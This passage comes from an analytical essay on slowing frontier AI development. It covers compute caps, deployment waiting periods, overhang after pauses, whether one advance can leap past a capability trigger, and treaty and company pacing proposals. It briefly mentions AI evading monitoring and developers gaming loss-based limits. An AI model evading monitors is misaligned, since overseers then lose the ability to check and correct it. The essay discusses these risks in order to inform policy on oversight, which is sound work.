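| Smooth trend, five years to go | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| One missing insight, at 0.2 a year | 33% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Three missing insights in sequence, each at 0.2 a year | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| One missing insight, at an unknown rate averaging 0.2 a year | 29% | 17% | 0.9 |

The last forecast is so heavy-tailed that its average wait is infinite, yet the policy still delays arrival by about 0.9 years on average.

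The forecasts differ more in how much the delay helps someone who needs two years to prepare. On a smooth trend with 18 months to go, the policy moves arrival to 30 months, so the preparations are certain to be finished in time. With five years to go, they would be finished in time even without the policy. If arrival depends on one missing insight, then in about 15% of cases the preparations are finished in time only because of the policy, and nobody can know beforehand which cases those will be.

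### Which input the policy slows

These figures assume that the policy halves whatever progress depends on. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that a policy can slow AI only by reducing an input, such as compute or labor, or by making developers use inputs less efficiently. If someone could find the missing insight at a whiteboard and test it on a small computer, halving everyone's compute would leave the chance of arrival at 33%.

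The truth is probably in between. The AI Futures Project assumes, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much compute for experiments yields about 2.5 times as much research effort. On that estimate, halving experiment compute cuts research effort by 24%. If insights arrive in proportion to effort, the chance of arrival within two years falls only from 33% to 26%, and the average delay is five months instead of eleven.

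In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 improvements to pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar argument, citing DeepSeek-V3, which came near the frontier despite limits on its developer's hardware.

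But half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch to the transformer supplied 72% of the gain in training efficiency, measured on a log scale, so blocking one advance of that size would matter more than blocking a dozen others. Barnett also found that the compute behind the more demanding innovations had doubled every year, so a fixed cap would block more of them over time.

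In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving a company's compute to safety research delays new capabilities if the compute comes from capability research, but leaves their dates unchanged if it comes from customers. Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

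The gap between the United States and China is a rough check on how much compute matters. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China but leads in research by only a few months. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improving 2.8-fold, a ninefold advantage should give a lead of about eleven months. However, Chinese developers can learn from published American methods and train on the outputs of American models. They would have less to copy if a compute limit applied to everyone, so the short lead probably understates how much such a limit would slow progress.

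### Estimates for slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues modeled what would happen to METR's time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A measures the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Compute then drives progress twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If training and experiment compute grow together and the horizon is a power of A × C, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon.

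The researchers fitted the model to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With these inputs, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

The delays are long because the slowdown never ends. If growth halves permanently in 2028, a milestone that was due in 2030 arrives in 2032, and one that was due in 2033 arrives in 2038. If growth halves for only two years, the delay is one year, however distant the milestone is.

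Adding human researchers to the model changes little, as halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays longer. When the model allowed for the slight leveling off in the data, the slowdown delayed AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues' most debatable assumption is that experiment compute, rather than labor, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Their model also predates the acceleration to a doubling time of 3.6 months, so both of its dates now look late. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and it is more useful as an estimate of how strongly progress depends on compute than as a forecast.

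Compute growth may slow without any policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the product. Investors will also want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next. A policy that limits compute growth would achieve less if growth was about to slow anyway.

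A forecaster at the AI Futures Project calculated the effect of stopping compute growth, using Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions from early 2026. If compute for both training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030. Going from there to superintelligence would take more than five years instead of 16 months. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, the automated coder would arrive in March 2031, about a year later than if growth had continued.

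The later halt does much less because it leaves the existing chips running. The forecaster estimates that experiment compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. If that compute stops growing, the rate of software progress falls toward 30% of what it would have been, but this takes years, so a project that is nearly finished is delayed little. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, so on that forecast a halt in 2027 would probably act more like the later one.

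Taking away chips already in use has a faster effect. A modified version of the same model suggests that cutting a company's research and training compute tenfold and holding it there would make progress about six times slower than freezing compute at its existing level (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times). Progress that would take six months under a freeze would then take about three years.

### Anthropic's six weeks

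In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. Only the training run is delayed. Research continues in the meantime, and the postponed run can use whatever the researchers learn. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a modeled delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days at the median, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. By comparison, if progress follows a smooth trend, a company that stopped all its work for six weeks would reach every later milestone six weeks late.

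Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects of both, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
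|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because the rule applies to one model after another. Researchers have weaker AI help at each stage, so the next model comes later too. But the effect is modest, because they can keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

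elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and a waiting period before deployment to slow it more in the longer run. They would ideally combine the two. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would let companies keep training new models during the waiting period. She worries that if they also had to stop training, better algorithms would accumulate unused.

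### What piles up during a pause

This unused stock is an overhang, capacity that builds up during a pause and that developers could use quickly when it ends. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years while training methods triple in efficiency each year. When the ban ends, a developer with the same chips can train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute before the ban.

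Normally, compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve threefold, which together raise effective compute about 12-fold. The ninefold gain, which arrives all at once, is therefore worth between ten and eleven months of normal progress. So the two-year ban delays AI by only a little over a year.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so threefold is also the low end of the range. At 60-fold a year, two years of stored improvements would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,600. Ordinary progress would be faster too, so lifting the ban would release about 18 months' worth of progress at that faster rate.

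Chips can pile up as well. If companies kept expanding their compute 4.1-fold a year throughout the ban, they would have 17 times as much at the end. Together with the better methods, that would return AI to its old trend as soon as the ban ended, so nothing due after that date would be delayed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this complete catch-up with a model in which progress resumes at the old rate, so that a two-year pause delays AI by two years. It puts the actual delay somewhere between the two.

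The missing-insight model has a more worrying implication if researchers can find the insight without large training runs but need one to turn it into AGI. Somebody then has a 33% chance of finding it during a two-year ban, and AGI would follow as soon as a developer could train it. In the other 67% of cases, the ban does not delay AGI, because the search has continued at full speed. The average delay is about four months. A person who expects rare breakthroughs therefore has reason to think that a ban on training alone would achieve little and that lifting it could be dangerous.

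Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the best-known case that a pause would raise the risk of a sudden jump, in a 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes. She thinks safety depends on researchers finding and correcting the faults in one system before they build a slightly stronger one. A jump removes many of those rounds of correction. Most pause proposals at the time did not restrict chip development, and she calculated that if the price-performance of chips kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after a decade. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, AI developers would get the whole gain immediately.

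At the same rate, better chips alone would add a factor of only 1.7 in two years. To reach 17, companies would have to keep buying far more chips even though they couldn't use them for large training runs. They might buy many anyway, since the same chips can serve customers. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* assumed much faster hardware progress, with three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last. That gives a factor of 64, compared with 2.3 at Belrose's rate.

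One reply is to limit chip production too. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that even without such a limit, a pause would slow the improvement of AI chips by shrinking the market for them.

Governments could also lift the ban gradually. If they raised the permitted scale of training just fast enough for effective compute to grow at its old rate of 12-fold a year, there would be no jump, and the full two-year delay would remain. Belrose doubts they would manage it, because countries that had not paused would be catching up and political pressure would favor a quick or haphazard exit.

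The ninefold figure may be too high, because researchers who can run fewer experiments learn less. Astral Codex Ten expects a pause to slow algorithmic progress very slightly, but Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies a much larger effect. If experiment compute stays constant and β is 1, A grows linearly instead of exponentially. If methods were improving threefold a year at the start, they would then improve 3.2-fold in two years instead of ninefold.

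The difference is much larger over a longer ban. Suppose a cap allows only a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous model would need today. If methods keep improving threefold a year, developers can build that model under the cap in just over four years. If methods improve linearly, it takes about 90 years. The linear estimate is probably too slow, since it leaves out growth in human and AI labor, and Barnett's small-scale innovations also point toward the shorter figure. But a policymaker who doesn't know how much algorithmic progress depends on compute can't tell whether the cap would last closer to four years or 90.

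*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause less helpful than it first appears from the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful. The arithmetic supports the weaker claim under most assumptions. A pause is harmful only if the sudden jump at its end does more damage than the extra time does good, and the size of the overhang can't establish that.

### What happened after other pauses

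Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' study of discontinuities and from a database with 135 entries on costs and production. He found no good example of a case in which an outside event interrupted a clear trend, some important input kept improving in the meantime, and progress then quickly returned toward the old trend.

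The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War had diverted industry to other work, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Heninger notes that people spend little on breaking this record. In a more valuable field, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

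Optical cables followed the expected curve more closely, with a pause and then a rapid return to trend. But progress paused because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once, which makes it a better example of several missing insights than of an overhang. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, is closer to a policy pause. Manufacturing improved during those years, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger could not find comparable cost data to check.

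Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed many of them under strict guidelines after a conference the following year. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may be slow to return. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap forward.

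His search is decent evidence about how pauses usually go, but weaker evidence about a two-year ban that ends completely on a fixed date, because history contains so few of those. If overhangs are rare because bans persist, an AI pause might also last much longer than planned. Their rarity would not show that stored-up progress would be harmless if a government did release it.

Readers of Heninger's work proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The Washington treaty of 1922 largely stopped battleship construction, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. One reader counted seven large American aircraft carriers and one small one at the start of the Second World War, and estimated that the fleet's carrier strength had grown more than eightfold by 1945. Engineers had spent the treaty years improving aircraft, so each new carrier was also far more useful than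 an earlier one would have been.

Heninger checked a data set on naval tonnage and found a pattern like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, some by a factor of ten. The blogger also argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the earlier treaty. Separating the effect of the treaty's end from that of war would require a major navy that was no longer bound by the limits and stayed at peace, but all five original signatories were at war by the end of 1941.

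## Slow now, slow on warning, or press on

A delay can do a lot of good, or it can do harm, depending on when it comes and how people use the time. Some people want to slow AI development now. Others would carry on until AI reaches a trigger, a measured level of capability or compute at which developers or governments have agreed to slow or stop. Still others think delay does more harm than good. Whether progress is heavy-tailed matters most to people who rely on triggers, because a single large advance could carry AI past the trigger and into danger before anyone reacts.

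### The case for slowing now

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared AI would kill everyone had spent 15 years trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Her first guess was that some effort to slow it was probably worthwhile. She pointed out that societies already hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

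The economic pressure to develop a technology can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this discovery into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans.

Grace also objects to treating a slowdown as worthless because it can't last forever. Funders could move money away from the riskiest research, companies could agree on when to pause, and governments could restrict compute, all without a world treaty. This case for slowing down doesn't depend on whether progress is heavy-tailed. But her examples also show that caution can do harm. Strep A would have killed about 15 million people over the three decades of the ban, and a vaccine might have saved some of them.

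Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thinks a long pause may do more good per year than a short one. One reason is that a good outcome may require solving several problems. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). This chance is 50% with no pause, and every ten years of pause halves the chance of failure. If there are four such problems, and success on each is independent, the chance of solving them all is f(x)⁴.

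| Length of pause (years) | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 65% | 17% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, each decade adds half as much as the decade before. With four problems, each year adds more than the last until about year ten, and with sixteen the returns would keep growing for thirty years. This assumes the problems are separate. If one discovery would solve all four, the returns would diminish from the start, as they do for a single problem.

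Dai adds that a long pause might give people time to enhance human intelligence, so that each new generation of researchers worked faster. Humanity might also be approaching the point where it could decide wisely about AI, and if so, the last few years before that point would be the most valuable. These reasons are speculative, and they support a pause of decades much better than one of two years.

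The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty for a pause of that length. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence, while people keep using existing systems. The paper estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

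They oppose waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. A ban on training also works only until somebody has trained a dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. During the wait, AI chips would also spread and become harder to track.

Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further advances could weaken it. They particularly wanted to stop before AI could do much of AI research. A year later, METR found that AI was probably already responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so the chance to stop before that point may be partly gone.

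### Whether one advance can leap over a trigger

People who prefer to wait for a warning hope to avoid most of the losses from a long halt. Safety research may be most useful when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so it could be best to approach the danger level and then stop. Rival companies may also agree more readily to halt at a set trigger than to halt immediately. A company that doesn't expect to reach the trigger soon, or expects to have good safeguards by then, gives up little by agreeing.

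The plan assumes that AI will cross the trigger well before it becomes dangerous. Suppose developers measure capability on a scale where advances multiply, such as effective compute, and the danger level is four times the trigger, T. A developer at some level c, below T, makes an advance that multiplies capability by M. The advance crosses the trigger if M is greater than T/c and passes the danger level if M is greater than 4T/c. If M follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of a, the chance that an advance that crosses the trigger also passes the danger level is

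(4T/c)^(−a) / (T/c)^(−a) = 4^(−a).

The starting level c cancels out, so a developer just below the trigger is no safer from an extreme overshoot than one that crosses it from far below.

| Tail index | Chance of clearing a fourfold margin | Chance of clearing a tenfold margin | Margin that keeps the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.6-fold |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1% | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 3.2% | 22-fold |
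| 1.2 | 19% | 6.3% | 46-fold |
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 100-fold |

Nobody has measured this index for AI. The transformer accounts for a large share of past gains, which suggests that the biggest steps could be even larger than a Pareto distribution implies. If so, a wider margin would help less than the table indicates.

But a leap doesn't require a breakthrough. Suppose each new model has ten times the effective compute of the last, and its developer tests only finished models. If the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere between two models on a log scale, there is a 40% chance that the first model to cross it has more than four times the effective compute needed to do so. Developers can remove this particular risk by testing during training, for example each time effective compute doubles.

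Slow reactions also use up the margin. At 12-fold growth a year, effective compute nearly doubles in three months. If it takes that long to confirm a test result and stop work, the fourfold margin shrinks to about 2.1-fold before the jump. The chance of passing the danger level then rises from 1.6% to 10% for an index of 3, and from 25% to 47% for an index of 1. Even with no jump, ordinary growth would cross the fourfold margin in less than seven months, so a trigger can fail because of slow decisions even if every advance is small.

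### Compute thresholds and limits on research

A developer decides how much compute a training run will use before starting it, so nobody needs to cross a compute threshold by surprise. But the amount of compute it takes to build a dangerous model can change suddenly.

The MIRI treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low even for 2025, when training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous.

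If the danger level is a hundred times the cap, as in the previous section's example, methods that improve threefold each year will use up the margin in just over four years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. A new advance of that size would use up 1.8 years' worth of the margin at once. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the transformer eventually saved far more, but developers gained most of that saving gradually, as they scaled up.

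An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), would have governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Yearly meetings could keep up with steady progress by cutting the threshold by two-thirds each time. But a 7.2-fold advance soon after a meeting would leave the threshold far too high until the next one.

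Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as compute. Even steady progress in algorithms would eventually make a treaty that controlled only chips ineffective. Their treaty bans clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after two and a half years, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. A sudden large advance could make the treaty unsafe with little warning. A different way of building AI might need so little compute that the thresholds would hardly matter.

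Heavy tails make research limits more urgent, but the steady loss of the margin is reason enough for them. Against this, limiting compute would itself slow research, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The research limits would also be hard to enforce, because ideas are harder to detect than buildings full of chips. Scher and colleagues think it helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These measures might work well against a large project, but they would be much weaker against two people with a new theory, who would become detectable only when they needed chips to test it.

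Negotiators would also have to agree on which compute to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement about whether thresholds should include only pretraining or also later training and the compute used to run a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training give different gains in capability for the same compute. A company could therefore stay under a pretraining limit and keep improving its models by other means.

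### The company proposals of November 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting what pretraining achieves rather than how much compute it uses. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a metric that companies could share. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word) is, on average, that of a coin toss. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

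Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him asking developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and more limits would follow.

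OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and to require adequate safeguards before AI passes each limit. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

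That is too harsh if the milestones are specific and an outsider judges whether a company has met them, but fair if each company judges for itself. Each new limit also adds another chance of a leap past the danger level. With ten limits in a row, each with its own fourfold margin, the chance of at least one such leap is about 15% if the tail index is 3 and 94% if it is 1.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward from reinforcement learning.

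A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also worries that developers would cheat. They could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a further concern that companies held back by a limit on pretraining would use the time to find better training methods.

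Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem but wouldn't answer Kaplan's objections.

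Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would leave uncontrolled. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a fixed limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because developers would have a stronger reason to improve everything except pretraining.

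Loss improves smoothly and developers can forecast it, so a breakthrough is unlikely to push a model past a loss limit by surprise. But a breakthrough in reinforcement learning could make a model far more capable at the same loss, so a model within the limit could become dangerous. The limit protects against sudden leaps in danger only if danger rises smoothly as loss falls. To address this, Kaplan proposes also tracking several other things, including the finished model's overall capability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

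Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because its benefits would be great. He wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and control over how fast the most advanced AI develops. The government could block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

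His limit on self-improvement is the 60- to 90-day waiting period for new models. Its advantage over a trigger is that it doesn't require anyone to know the danger level. Even if a new model turns out to be a leap in capability, it can't start work on its successor until the wait ends. But the wait gives little protection if the new model is itself dangerous, because the company has already built it and somebody could steal it.

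Amodei's critics think his plan is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Lifland is right, the United States can't get that much time by slowing down unilaterally.

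The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, either its own "Plan A" or the MIRI treaty. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, "Plan B" would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Lifland also prefers caps on research compute to rules that block models at a certain level of capability. This makes sense because AI could easily jump past the level that triggers a block. A cap slows progress the whole time, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the right moment to act.

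### The case for pressing on

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who studied pretraining innovations) co-founded the AI company Mechanize. In a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he argued that a pause might never end. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so more and more people could break the pause, and governments would need increasingly intrusive worldwide controls to maintain it. Scher and colleagues base the MIRI treaty on much the same forecast, but they conclude that governments should restrict research before enforcement reaches home computers.

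Jeffrey Heninger found that governments seldom lift bans completely, which gives Barnett's fear some support. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work. But they leave the details open, and an official who lifted the ban too early would take far more blame than one who kept it too long. Scher and colleagues reply that AI also threatens freedom if there is no treaty, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence.

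Delaying advanced AI could also let people die whom it would have saved. Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mainly considers the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In a simple version of the argument, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended aging, and everyone kept the yearly death rate of a healthy young adult, they might live about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

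That figure compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, but most people who want to slow AI are asking for a delay. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused, provided that it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If new cures took years to reach patients, a smaller reduction would be enough.

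In Dai's example with four problems, the chance of success rises by about two percentage points a year over the first five years, three times what is needed. But he chose those numbers only as an illustration, and he defined success as a nearly ideal future rather than survival. If safety researchers could cut the risk by only 0.1 points a year, people now alive would lose by waiting. So the disagreement is largely about how much safer a year of work would make AI, which nobody has measured well.

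Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Unlike pressing on without interruption, this requires developers to stop at the right point, so it has the same weakness as a plan to slow down on warning. If one advance can take AI from well below human ability to far above it, there may be no safe point at which to pause.

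The strongest disagreement with this calculation is about whose lives it should include. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if all future generations count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Many people now alive also care about what happens after they die, so even a calculation limited to their interests should count more than how long they live. But asking today's sick and elderly to give up a possible cure needs a better justification than a guess that the extra time will be useful.

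### Extreme losses can count on both sides

Supporters of every position must also allow for losses so large that they dominate the calculation. This is a separate issue from the size of advances. When losses are heavy-tailed, most of the expected harm can come from very unlikely outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

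Weitzman's own result was more extreme. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so a careful estimate has a power-law tail of very bad outcomes, for much the same reason that an unknown hazard rate gives a heavy-tailed wait. Let y be the fall in the logarithm of future consumption. In standard economic models, an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and its value grows as e^(ηy), where η measures people's aversion to risk. The chance of a fall greater than y shrinks only as a power of y. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of one more guaranteed dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything to provide that dollar.

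The main objection is that the infinity comes from the welfare model, which assumes that losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result holds only under special conditions, which include a heavy enough tail and unlimited losses of this kind. Even human extinction can be treated as a finite loss.

Weitzman recognized that a realistic calculation needed some limit on losses. With a limit, the expected loss is finite, but it can still depend mostly on where the limit is and on the chance of outcomes nobody has observed. This is enough to justify large safety margins for AI. A 1.6% chance of leaping past the danger level is very large when the possible harm is human extinction rather than a software bug.

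But Weitzman's argument can also count against delay. During a pause, a covert project might build superintelligence with fewer precautions, or a government might use the tools for enforcing the pause to make its own power permanent. The world would also wait longer for any help AI could give against engineered pandemics or war. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without a pause, the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

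If the worst possible loss is finite and the same in both cases, the choice depends on the probability of catastrophe. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) of existential risk over the next century from sources other than AI add up to about 9%, or 0.09% a year. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would immediately end all of those risks. A year's delay would then lower the total risk if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.09 percentage points, which is about an eighth of the reduction required in the calculation for people now alive. A pause would also have to make up for any new danger it created. If enforcing it added a 0.2% chance each year of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, the required reduction would rise to about 0.3 points.
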